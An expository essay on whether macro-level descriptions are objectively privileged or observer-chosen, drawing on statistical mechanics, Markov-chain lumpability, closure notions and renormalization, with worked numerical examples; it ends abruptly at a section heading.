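# Are some coarse-grainings objectively privileged, or does the observer choose them?

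## What is a coarse-graining, and what would make one privileged?

A coarse-graining is a way of describing a system in less detail. It sorts the system's fully detailed states, called microstates, into groups called macrostates, so that every microstate belongs to exactly one group. Formally, it is a many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates. Thermodynamics, economics and ordinary speech all depend on such descriptions. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether anything in a system makes some groupings the right ones, or whether the choice always depends on what an observer can measure, do or care about.

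The microstate of the air in a room gives the position and velocity of every molecule. Temperature leaves out almost all of that detail. It is proportional to the molecules' average squared speed, so it would not change if two identical molecules swapped velocities or one drifted across the room. Temperature is a high-level variable, meaning that the microstate fixes its value but an immense number of microstates share that value. It is steady only when there are many particles. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives its relative fluctuation as one over the square root of the number of particles, which is 10 percent for a hundred particles and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³.

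Different measurements can produce the same grouping. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume sort the microstates exactly as temperature and entropy do. When measurements produce different groupings, one may be finer than the other, as when separate readings for each corner of a room replace a single reading for the whole room. It may also be that neither grouping is a more detailed version of the other.

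Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition, and even small systems have many. Four microstates have 15: one puts them all together, one keeps them all apart, seven make two groups and six make three. The table in NIST's *Set Partitions*, part of the US standards agency's library of mathematical functions, gives 4,140 partitions for eight states, 115,975 for ten and more than 5.8 trillion for nineteen. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 joint states, and almost none of the partitions of those states has a name or a use. The approximation formula on the same page puts the number of these partitions at nearly two thousand digits.

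### Tools for comparing descriptions

Suppose the four-state system moves in steps. From state 1, 2 or 3, it jumps to one of those three with equal probability, and it never leaves state 4. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state.

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
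| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) uses a four-state chain of this kind and merges the first three states. The merged system has two macrostates and never leaves the one it starts in. If we instead group 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the chance of landing in {2, 3} is two thirds from state 1 and zero from state 4. The macrostate {1, 4} therefore has no definite transition probability until someone specifies how often each of its two states occurs.

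Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable tells an observer on average about another. One bit is what it takes to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two coins tossed separately share 0 bits, while a tossed coin and a photograph of it share 1. As a formula,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. In the four-state system, let all four present states be equally likely. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the present state still lacks about 1.58 bits in three cases out of four and nothing in the other, an average of 1.19. The mutual information between present and next state is the difference, 0.81 bits. A different assumption about how often each state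 occurs gives a different figure: if the system is certain to be in state 4, the mutual information is zero, because there was nothing left to learn.

Mutual information alone does not distinguish cause from symptom. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one. Reading the barometer is an observation, while pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(x), which sets a variable to the value x from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. Intervening on a macrostate takes extra care because setting a temperature also puts the molecules in some particular arrangement. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) sets a macrostate by setting each of its n microstates with weight 1/n. For {1, 4}, this gives a one-third chance of landing in {2, 3}. Weighting state 1 over state 4 by nine to one would raise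 that chance to three fifths.

The last tool is supervenience, the philosopher's term for how the levels are related. High-level facts (A) supervene on low-level ones (B) when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* puts it, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Two rooms with the same microstate must have the same temperature, though rooms at the same temperature may differ in nearly every molecule. Sometimes the low-level facts must include more than the object itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper depend only on where the ink lies, but being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where, so even an exact copy can be counterfeit.

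Supervenience does not help us choose among coarse-grainings, because every function of the microstate supervenes on it. This includes all 15 partitions of the four states and all 4,140 partitions of eight. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn's complaint that supervenience is usually uninteresting by itself and that the reason it holds is the interesting part.

### Three senses of "privileged"

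A coarse-graining would be privileged outright if the system's microstates and the laws they follow determined the grouping, with no further choice by anyone, much as a number determines its prime factors.

A weaker claim is that a coarse-graining is privileged relative to a criterion. Someone states the criterion, and facts about the system then determine which grouping meets it. One such criterion is that each macrostate's transition probabilities must not depend on the mix of microstates behind it. In the four-state system, six of the 15 partitions meet this criterion, including the two trivial ones, which keep all the states separate or lump them all together. (Shalizi and Moore mention the second kind as an easy way to be right, since a forecaster who recognises only one macrostate can predict it forever without error.) If exactly two groups are also required, only {1, 2, 3} with {4}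 remains. The transition matrix determines that result once the two requirements are set, but the requirements themselves come from outside the matrix.

A coarse-graining is convergent if every observer of some broad kind reaches it, whatever their other differences. Two civilisations with different senses and needs might both arrive at temperature, for example. The observers need not have agreed on a criterion beforehand, but convergence still depends on which kind of observer is considered. Observers who all have small memories, or who all live among objects of about the same size, may agree because of what they have in common. Conversely, a coarse-graining could be privileged outright but too hard for anyone to find.

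The view opposed to all three is that the choice is wholly observer-relative, so one partition of a system stands out from the rest only because of an observer's instruments, aims or habits. Some physics makes this view attractive. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) motivates its definition of entropy with an observer who cannot distinguish the microstates within a macrostate and therefore assigns them equal probability. The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, distinguishes intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. Pumping blood is intrinsic to hearts because they do it whatever anybody thinks. An observer-relative feature exists only under an interpretation that someone assigns from outside, and Searle puts the symbols of a computer program in this class.

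Mentioning an observer does not settle the matter, though, because observers are also physical systems. The physics paper *Coarse grains* discusses the case of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. To distinguish them, an observer has to interact with them, and the effects of that interaction reach the macroscopic level. The paper concludes that the dynamics has to include the observer.

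Which of these views is right matters in practice when people state goals in high-level terms, for example when they ask an AI system to avoid harm or respect human agency. Such a goal divides the detailed states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. If that division were privileged outright, a capable enough system could in principle find it by studying the world. If it is privileged only relative to a criterion, whoever sets the goal must also supply the criterion.

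### Why a criterion does not make the choice arbitrary

A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference, but once the road is specified as the frame, the speed is a fact. Similarly, once a criterion for being privileged is stated, whether a coarse-graining meets it is a fact.

A case from the history of physics shows how little freedom an observer may have in choosing a coarse-graining. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann derived the distribution of molecules in a gas at equilibrium by dividing the possible states of a single molecule into cells and counting the ways to spread the molecules over them. Frigg (2008) observes in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* that nothing in classical mechanics suggests or justifies such a division. Yet most divisions would have failed. Boltzmann first divided the scale of energy, which gave the wrong distribution. Cells of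 equal size along the axes of position and momentum gave the right one, now called the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. The cells also could not be too small, because the derivation needs many molecules in each. Once Boltzmann had chosen which distribution to derive, he had no say in which cells would yield it. Frigg reasonably asks what separates good partitions from bad ones, apart from the fact that the good ones yield the known law.

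Liu and Zhang (2026) generalize this point in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, where a coarse-graining counts as an improvement only relative to a stated attribute and a stated class of allowed coarse-grainings. Once those are fixed, they write, the judgment is "determined, not subjective". In one example, they shrink two 450-node networks to nine nodes each, one for each community of densely linked nodes. The attribute is cohesion, measured in three ways. All three measures rose in a network of loosely connected communities, where edge density went from 0.02 to 0.75. All three fell in a network whose communities form a ring, where edge density went from 0.32 to 0.25. Both cases used the same criterion and type of reduction, so the opposite judgments came from differences between the networks.

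The criterion matters too. Liu and Zhang also average an irregular 81-cornered polygon down to nine corners. By their measures, the result is further from rotational symmetry than the original but closer to dihedral symmetry, which includes mirror reflections. A researcher would therefore report an improvement if they asked only about dihedral symmetry, but not if they required both.

So the charge of arbitrariness has some force against the criterion. Liu and Zhang concede that without an independent reason for choosing the attribute, the exercise may only restate that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". They propose justifying the attribute before looking for a grouping that does well on it. Even a well-justified criterion may not single out one coarse-graining, since several can tie for the best score.

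### The microstates are a description too

The discussion so far has assumed a list of microstates, but someone had to choose what each state includes, and that choice affects whether the system appears to have a memory. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle moving at constant velocity. If each state includes only the particle's position, the present state does not determine the next one, and a forecaster also needs the previous position. If each state includes both position and velocity, the present state is enough.

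Physics may not have a single most detailed description that we could use by default. Rizi notes that the languages of physics are redundant, since many coordinate systems can describe the same facts, and that some pairs of theories describe the same physics with different basic ingredients. For example, in one dimension of space and one of time, the sine-Gordon model is built from bosons and the Thirring model from fermions, yet the two are exactly equivalent. Liu and Zhang accordingly treat the microscopic level as one of several structured descriptions of a system.

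How serious this problem is depends on the criterion. Renaming the states does no harm, because four states have the same 15 partitions under any labels. But a new vocabulary can change which partitions look simple. Suppose two people describe the same two coins, which have four joint states. For the person who records the face of each coin, "the second coin shows heads" is a simple condition and "the coins match" is a compound one. For the person who records the first coin's face and whether the coins match, the reverse is true. A criterion that favors simplicity will therefore rank the partitions defined by these conditions differently for the two people.

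Continuous quantities raise a similar problem about cell size. Cells of equal width in speed have unequal widths in energy, so an instruction to treat all states evenly has no definite meaning until someone specifies the variable. Boltzmann's unsuccessful cells, for example, were evenly spaced in energy.

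## Are macrostates set by the observer or by the system's own dynamics?

The best evidence that observers choose macrostates comes from entropy. Boltzmann's formula is S = k log W, where S is the entropy of a macrostate, k is a physical constant and W is the volume of all the microstates in that macrostate. Someone who groups the microstates differently will get a different W, and so a different entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The law therefore concerns a quantity that depends on how the microstates are grouped, even though it looks like a law about matter alone.

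The physicist E. T. Jaynes accepted this consequence. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), he argued that a physical object has no entropy until someone lists the variables that define its thermodynamic state. His example was a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments might use temperature, pressure and volume, and another temperature, strain and electric polarization. The entropy is a function of different variables in each case, so Jaynes considered it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the variables.

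### The entropy of mixing

Suppose a partition divides a box into two equal halves, each holding one mole of a different ideal gas at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads into twice its former volume, and its entropy rises by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. The total increase is 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, however similar the two gases are. If both halves hold the same gas, the increase is zero. Physicists call this sudden drop from 11.5 to zero the Gibbs paradox.

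Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, credits the solution to J. Willard Gibbs, who published it in the 1870s. To restore two different gases after mixing, an experimenter must return each one to its own half, which takes work. To restore a single gas, the experimenter only has to put the partition back, because the temperature, pressure and quantity are then the same as before. Each molecule need not return to the side it came from. The jump therefore comes from what people mean by "restore", and nothing in the molecules' motion has to change abruptly. Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, reports an apparent consensus that the thermodynamic version of the paradox is not mysterious, since two gases either can or cannot be separated in practice. McGlynn (2025) recommends Jaynes's treatment to physics teachers as logically consistent.

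Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, which differ only in that the second dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium. Today's chemists assign zero entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, which is consistent with every measurement they can make. A century later, chemists with a supply of Whifnium fill one half of the box with each kind and assign 11.5 joules per kelvin to the mixing. Every atom might follow the same path in both cases.

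The larger figure has physical consequences. A piston made of Whifnium lets the second kind of argon through but not the first, so the first kind pushes the piston as the gas expands. At 300 kelvin, this yields about 1.7 kilojoules of work. A second piston, permeable only to the first kind, yields the same amount. The total would lift 350 kilograms by a metre, and a chemist who knew of only one argon could not obtain it. If that chemist watched the pistons move, they would see heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work with no apparent change in the argon, which the second law forbids.

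Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. He therefore restates the second law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define the macrostate. He also doesn't expect a final list of variables, since a third experimenter might discover that the second kind of argon is itself a mixture.

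### Ignorance or control?

Critics object that Jaynes makes physics depend on what people know. Shalizi and Moore call it absurd that, on this view, an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Shalizi has also argued that equating entropy with an observer's uncertainty reverses the arrow of time. Under the laws of mechanics, uncertainty about the exact microstate of an isolated system stays constant between measurements, and each measurement reduces it on average. An observer who kept measuring would therefore find the entropy falling, whereas the entropy of real systems rises.

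These objections are strong against the idea that entropy is whatever a particular person doesn't know, but weaker against another reading that Jaynes gave in 1965, in which W measures how much control an experimenter has over the microstate. An experimenter who can set only a few macroscopic variables can confine the initial microstate only to a region of some volume W₀. The laws of mechanics move and distort this region but preserve its volume. For the experiment to end in the same macrostate every time, that macrostate must contain the whole region after it has moved, so its volume must be at least W₀. Entropy therefore cannot fall in a reproducible experiment. This argument depends on which variables the experimenter can control, but not on what the experimenter knows about the microscopic details.

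*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends a view that seems more objective, in which entropy is a property of the individual system. The system's exact microstate lies in some macrostate, and the size of that macrostate determines the entropy. The paper argues that this is the entropy to which the second law applies when a system is out of equilibrium. But someone must first divide the microstates into macrostates, and the proposal does not tell us how.

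Jaynes himself limits the observer's freedom. In the 1992 paper, he says experimenters may choose any variables they wish, but the second law will work for them only if those variables have reproducible connections with one another, such as an equation of state. The experimenter's choice of variables cannot create such connections.

### Entropy for any measurement

Recent work generalizes Jaynes's point to arbitrary measurements. Observational entropy takes a measurement, treats each possible outcome as a macrostate, and combines two kinds of missing information. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and covers Vᵢ microstates, then

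S = Σ pᵢ (log Vᵢ − log pᵢ).

The first term counts the microstates consistent with an outcome, and the second measures uncertainty about the outcome. If two bits are both certainly 0, someone who reads both assigns zero entropy. Someone who reads only the first assigns one bit of entropy, because two joint states are consistent with that reading, and someone who reads neither assigns two bits.

Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, define entropy using a prior as well as the state and the measurement. The prior is an initial estimate of how likely each microstate is, given known constraints such as a fixed average energy. Many priors are valid for the same system, and they yield different entropies. Only priors that look like the system's long-run average behavior under coarse measurements lead to a second law.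 The physicist may choose the measurement freely, but the system's dynamics determine which priors lead to a second law for that measurement.

*Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (Rubino, Brukner and Manzano, 2026) examines instruments that cannot distinguish nearby energy levels. A less precise instrument changes the measured work and entropy production, and it may make an irreversible process look reversible or a reversible one look irreversible. Yet the relations among these quantities hold at every level of precision. For example, the average work needed to drive a system from one thermal state to another is at least the difference in free energy (the energy available for work), provided both are defined at the same precision.

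A footnote in the paper also shows that an instrument's precision does not by itself determine a coarse-graining. Suppose energy levels are 0.1 units apart and the instrument can resolve differences of 0.15. It cannot distinguish level 1 from level 2, or level 2 from level 3, but it can distinguish level 1 from level 3. Grouping all indistinguishable pairs would put level 2 in two groups. Rubino and colleagues instead divide the energy scale into equal intervals starting from the lowest level, and they note that another starting point would have worked as well.

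Mukherjee (2025), in *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory*, objects that agents with different coarse-grainings may disagree about whether a system has reached equilibrium. In the extreme case, an agent who puts all the microstates into one cell will always say that it has, because nothing that agent can observe ever changes. Mukherjee wants a notion of equilibrium that holds for every possible agent and argues that standard quantum theory cannot provide one. He proposes adding random terms to the equations of quantum mechanics that would have observable effects in large systems. If he is right about the standard theory, Jaynes's conclusion holds for current physics and avoiding it would require new physics.

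### Closed coarse-grainings

The reply from dynamics starts with the fact that some macrostates are much better than others at predicting their own future. The criterion from the four-state example, that a macrostate's transition probabilities must not depend on the mix of microstates behind it, picks out the coarse-grainings known as closed, or lumpable. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell gave the standard condition in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from microstate i to microstate j in one step. For any two macrostates A and B, which may be the same, the sum

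Σ pᵢⱼ over all j in B

must have the same value for every microstate i in A. Once someone knows that the system is in A, learning which microstate it occupies does not improve a forecast of the next macrostate.

A system of two independent bits shows how selective this condition is. At each step, the first bit flips with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. The probability of staying in state 00 is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and similar products give the other transition probabilities.

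| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 01 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

One grouping records only whether the bits are equal, so its macrostates are {00, 11} and {01, 10}. The chance that the bits are unequal at the next step is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 from 00 and 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 from 11. The chance of going from unequal to equal is also 0.26 from either 01 or 10, so this grouping is closed.

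Another grouping records only whether both bits are 0, so its macrostates are {00} and {01, 10, 11}. The chance of moving to 00 is 0.18 from 01, 0.08 from 10 and 0.02 from 11. The grouping fails because the probability of moving from the second macrostate to the first depends on which microstate the system is in.

The three other ways of separating one state from the remaining three fail for the same reason, as do all six partitions that merge one pair and leave two states alone. For instance, if 00 and 01 are merged, the chance of reaching 10 is 0.08 from 00 but 0.02 from 01. Grouping by the first bit or by the second works because each bit flips at its own rate regardless of the other. The two trivial partitions always work. In total, five of the 15 partitions are closed.

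So the transition matrix excludes two thirds of the possible groupings, whatever anyone would like to measure, but it leaves more than one. "First bit", "second bit" and "are the bits equal" are all closed, and none is a more detailed version of another. Someone could choose among them by asking for the variable that changes least often, which is the first bit, but this would be an additional criterion. Closure also doesn't establish that the two bits, rather than their equality, are the system's real parts. As with the two coins, which variable looks derived depends on the vocabulary, and all three are closed in either vocabulary.

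### From a question to its macrostates

Shalizi and Moore accept that the observer has some freedom in choosing macrostates and that the system's dynamics constrain the choice. They start with an observer who can measure certain quantities and wants to predict them. The measurements sort the microstates into groups, but knowing the current group may not be enough to predict future measurements well, because past measurements can add information that the present one lacks. The observer can then look for further variables until past measurements no longer improve the predictions. Shalizi and Moore propose that the groups reached at that point are good macrostates. Given the initial measurements, they say, there is a unique coarsest refinement for which the past adds no predictive information.

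Shalizi and Moore sort histories of measurements into classes they call causal states. Two histories belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, even if they look quite different. Causal states contain everything in the record that helps with prediction, and they require less information to specify than any other classification that does so.

Sorting histories may show that the observer needs another variable. A ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, so the present field alone doesn't predict the response well. An observer can track those earlier fields or measure the magnetization instead. Sorting may also show that the observer has been drawing a useless distinction. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals behave identically when turned end to end. An instrument that assigned them a forward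 or backward direction would produce random readings, and merging the two directions would lose no predictive power.

In the two-bit system, an observer who wants to predict the first bit needs to track only that bit, because that grouping is already closed. An observer who wants to predict whether both bits will be 0 needs more detail. If all four states are equally likely to begin with and the bits are not both 0 now, the chance that they will be at the next step is about 9 percent. If the observer also remembers that both were 0 one step earlier, the chance rises to 14 percent, because the system is then more likely to be in 01, the state from which a return to 00 is most likely. Of the five closed groupings, only the one that keeps all four states separate can answer this observer's question. Observers choose the question, but not how much detail is needed to answer it.

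Shalizi and Moore sum up their position by saying that "Nature has no preferred questions", although each question we ask has a definite answer. This would explain why several levels of description can be correct for the same fluid. Hydrodynamics predicts local densities, while thermodynamics predicts totals and averages for the whole system. Local densities give more detail than is needed to predict the totals, which are themselves too coarse to predict local densities. In the terms used here, macrostates are privileged relative to a two-part criterion: they must predict well, and they must predict the quantities the observer asked about.

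### Three kinds of closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop the idea by comparing natural systems to computers. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They ask when a natural system has a level that is self-contained in this way, and define three kinds of closure.

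A macroscopic process has informational closure if the complete microscopic history provides no more information about the process's future than the complete macroscopic history does.

Causal closure compares the distinctions the two forecasters need to make. Each forecaster groups together histories that lead to the same forecast, much as Shalizi and Moore do. The process is causally closed if the two resulting sets of classes match one to one. Every microscopic difference that affects the macroscopic future is then visible at the macroscopic level.

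For computational closure, the microscopic forecaster has the larger task of predicting the system's whole microscopic future. The process is computationally closed if merging the classes needed for this prediction yields the classes needed for macroscopic prediction. Scientists could then obtain the macroscopic theory by simplifying the microscopic one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For coarse-grainings of the system's present state, either one also implies computational closure. The converse is false, because a macroscopic theory can be a simplified version of the microscopic theory and still omit a microscopic difference that would improve its forecasts.

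They also connect these definitions to lumpability. Kemeny and Snell's condition is the strong form, which depends only on the transition probabilities. When it holds for the system's microscopic causal states, it guarantees all three kinds of closure. In the weak form, the macrostates have proper transition probabilities only if the system starts with particular probabilities for its microstates. The weak form guarantees only computational closure, and disturbing those starting probabilities can destroy it.

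One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model, in which n gas molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. A microstate lists the chamber of every molecule, so 40 molecules have about a trillion microstates. The macrostate is the number of molecules in the left chamber. If that number is 30 and q is one half, it will fall by one with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375, rise by one with probability 0.125, and otherwise stay the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left. The count is therefore closed, and an experimenter who sets it would gain no further control over its future by also choosing which molecules are on the left.

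A single system can have several closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker moving at random on a network whose nodes form tightly connected communities. The walker's future community can be predicted from its current one without knowing the exact node. The size of its future community can likewise be predicted from the size of its current one, without knowing which community of that size it is in. In general, the closed coarse-grainings of a system form a lattice, an ordering from fine to coarse in which branches can separate and rejoin. In the two-bit system, the full description is at the bottom, the trivial one is at the top, and the other three closed groupings are side by side in the middle.

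A closed variable can be uninteresting, or even impractical to measure. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. Each cell's new value is 0 if the sum of its old value and its two neighbors' old values is even, and 1 if the sum is odd. Because every cell contributes to exactly three sums, the number of 1s stays even if it starts even, and stays odd if it starts odd. Whether the number is even or odd is therefore perfectly predictable, but to find out which it is, an observer has to read every cell correctly, because misreading a single cell reverses the answer.

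Random noise is also closed. If a third bit, set by a fresh coin toss at every step, is added to the two-bit system, the microscopic details don't help predict it because it is unpredictable. Rosas and colleagues respond by comparing the predictive models that different variables require. A model of pure noise needs only one state, as does a model of a constant, so they put both in the same trivial class. They also count two exact copies of a variable as one. This reduces the number of levels, but not always to one. The three closed groupings in the middle of the two-bit lattice all remain because they change at different rates (0.1, 0.2 and 0.26).

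Rosas and colleagues say their "causal closure" supports claims about interventions only if the microscopic description includes everything relevant. Otherwise, it describes the best available predictions. Hoel objects more generally that closure does not measure how much a macrostate contributes as a cause.

### How close to closed, and over how long?

Exact closure often depends on exact symmetry. The count in the Ehrenfest model is closed because all the molecules are equally likely to move. In the two-bit system, the number of 1s would also be closed if both bits flipped with probability 0.1. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.101, it would not be closed, because the chance of going from one 1 to none would be 0.0909 from 01 and 0.0899 from 10. The strict definition rules out the variable over this difference of a tenth of a percentage point, though few people would discard a useful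 variable for that reason.

One remedy is to measure how far a grouping is from being closed and accept any that is close enough. One measure is how many bits of information the exact microstate provides about the next macrostate beyond those the present macrostate provides. For the original two-bit system, in which each of the four states occurs equally often in the long run, the measure gives these results.

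| Largest loss accepted, in bits per step | Partitions that pass, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 13 |
| 0.06 | 15 |

The grouping that records whether both bits are 0 loses about 0.03 bits, because the full microstate provides 0.29 bits about the next value of this variable and the present value provides only 0.26. A forecaster might accept losing a tenth of the available information to avoid measuring each bit separately, but an engineer for whom a missed 00 would be disastrous might not. A strict enough tolerance gives the same result as allowing no loss, and a loose enough one allows every grouping. The transition matrix determines how much each grouping loses, but how much loss is acceptable depends on what the forecast is for.

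The time between observations also matters. If someone looks at the two-bit system only once every 20 steps, even a complete reading gives only about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the next. No grouping can lose more than that, so all 15 groupings fall within any ordinary tolerance. Shalizi and Moore make the same point about a litre of gas whose pressure and energy an observer measures once a year. Each reading is then useless for predicting the next, so the best set of macrostates has only one member.

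Some materials have no single natural time scale. Ordinary glass is brittle under a sudden stress but effectively liquid under a very slow one. Spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, respond differently to magnetic fields of different frequencies, over a range of sixteen orders of magnitude. Over a given period, such a material is practically confined to some of its possible arrangements because the barriers to the others are too high to cross in that time. Over a longer period, it crosses them, and a description that treats it as confined fails. Maes (2025), in *What is Nonequilibrium?*, likewise says the distinction between equilibrium and nonequilibrium depends on the scales of time, energy and length that someone chooses to examine.

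The choice of time scale also affects comparisons between levels. Shalizi and Moore define predictive efficiency as the share of the information in a state that bears on the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are still useful a millisecond later, giving an efficiency of 0.87. The full microstate has an efficiency of only about 0.5, and that is over a nanosecond. The internal energy's efficiency would be almost one over a nanosecond, and the microstate's would be almost zero over a millisecond. In this case the macrostate is more efficient at either interval, so a physicist need not settle the time scale before preferring it.

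This may be why closure can seem both objective and subjective. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a level of reality well defined if it has closure, yet lists closure among the subjective characteristics of emergent phenomena. Both descriptions are reasonable, because how much a grouping loses over a given interval is a fact about the system, but people choose the interval and how much loss to accept.

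The results are more sensitive to these choices in some systems than in others. In the two-bit system, a small change in tolerance admits four more groupings, but temperature works well across a wide range of materials and for people with very different purposes. Checking for closure can show that temperature works in each case, but it doesn't explain why the same variable works in materials whose microscopic parts are so different. Shalizi and Moore say that, as far as they know, nobody has an answer. Renormalization, in which physicists coarse-grain a model repeatedly to see which features survive, addresses part of this question.

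## Does renormalization discover the right variables?

Renormalization is a method for finding which features of a physical model still matter at large scales. A physicist replaces small groups of parts with single parts, works out how the new parts interact, and repeats the process. *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (Arz, 2026) traces the grouping step to Leo Kadanoff in 1966 and the general theory to Kenneth Wilson in the early 1970s. If the same few quantities still matter after repeated grouping in very different materials, the choice of high-level variables may not be up to the physicist.

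### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of spins that each equal +1 or −1, like tiny magnets pointing up or down. Each neighbouring pair multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^K if its two spins agree and by e^(−K) if they differ. The coupling K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature, so a hot chain has a small K. At K = 1, two neighbours are about 7.4 times as likely to agree as to differ.

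To coarse-grain the chain, keep spins 1, 3, 5 and so on, and add up the probabilities for both values of every spin in between. The quickest derivation, which appears in *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015), uses the fact that the product of two spins s and s′ is always +1 or −1. The factor for one pair is therefore

e^(Kss′) = cosh K (1 + ss′ tanh K).

Spin 2 belongs to two pairs, whose combined factor is

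cosh²K (1 + s₁s₂ tanh K)(1 + s₂s₃ tanh K).

Now multiply out the brackets and add the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. The terms that contain s₂ once cancel. In the term that contains it twice, s₂² = 1. This leaves

2 cosh²K (1 + s₁s₃ tanh²K).

Apart from a constant, this is the factor for a single pair made of spins 1 and 3, with a new coupling K′ that satisfies

tanh K′ = tanh²K.

The result is another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Starting from K = 1, three steps give these values:

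| Spins kept | K | tanh K | Correlation length, in remaining spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.76 | 3.67 |
| Every 2nd | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.84 |
| Every 4th | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Every 8th | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The correlation between neighbours is tanh K, and between spins r places apart it is (tanh K)^r. The correlation length, the distance over which this falls to about 37 percent, is −1/ln(tanh K). Each step squares tanh K, which doubles its logarithm and halves the correlation length measured in lattice spacings. The physical length stays the same because the remaining spins are twice as far apart.

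### Fixed points and universality

A fixed point is a set of couplings that the step leaves unchanged. The correlation length at a fixed point must equal half of itself, so it is either zero or infinite (Holovatch 2018, *Introduction to renormalization*). The chain has one fixed point of each kind. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at infinite K, which means zero temperature, they all agree. Every other starting value leads toward K = 0. Singh and Singh (2024) use this in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* to recover the known result that the chain has no phase transition.

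In two or three dimensions there is another fixed point between these extremes, where the correlation length is infinite. A magnet moves toward it as the steps are repeated if it is exactly at the critical temperature, T_c, where it loses its magnetization. A magnet slightly above T_c eventually moves toward disorder, and one slightly below it toward complete order. In the three-dimensional Ising model, each halving of the number of spins along an edge roughly triples the distance from T_c. A magnet three times as far from T_c therefore has half the correlation length, so the correlation length grows as 1/|T − T_c|^ν, where ν = ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. Numbers like ν are called critical exponents.

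A quantity is relevant if its distance from the fixed point grows at each renormalization step, and irrelevant if that distance shrinks. The Ising model has two relevant quantities, temperature and magnetic field. A weak extra interaction between second neighbours is irrelevant. It shifts the critical temperature but does not change the critical exponents.

All systems that approach the same fixed point share its exponents, which is called universality. Holovatch's examples include magnets such as iron fluoride, whose spins point along a single axis, and fluids such as xenon and carbon dioxide. At about 31°C and 73 atmospheres, liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide become indistinguishable. Just below that temperature, the difference between their densities varies as (T_c − T)^β, and so does the magnetization of the magnet near its own critical temperature. In both cases β is about 0.326, so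 halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces either quantity by about 20 percent. For magnets whose spins can turn in a plane, β is 0.347, and for those whose spins can turn in any direction, it is 0.366.

Universality is the best evidence from physics that some high-level features don't depend on an observer. Materials with almost nothing in common at the atomic level share the same critical exponents, and nobody chose those exponents. McKenzie counts universality, unlike closure, among the objective characteristics of emergence.

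However, Rizi notes that critical universality appears only near a continuous phase transition, so it does not cover carbon dioxide in an ordinary room. A physicist also cannot learn from universality which variable to measure. The exponent β describes magnetization in one material and a density difference in the other, and someone had to discover that these two play the same role.

### What depends on the blocking rule

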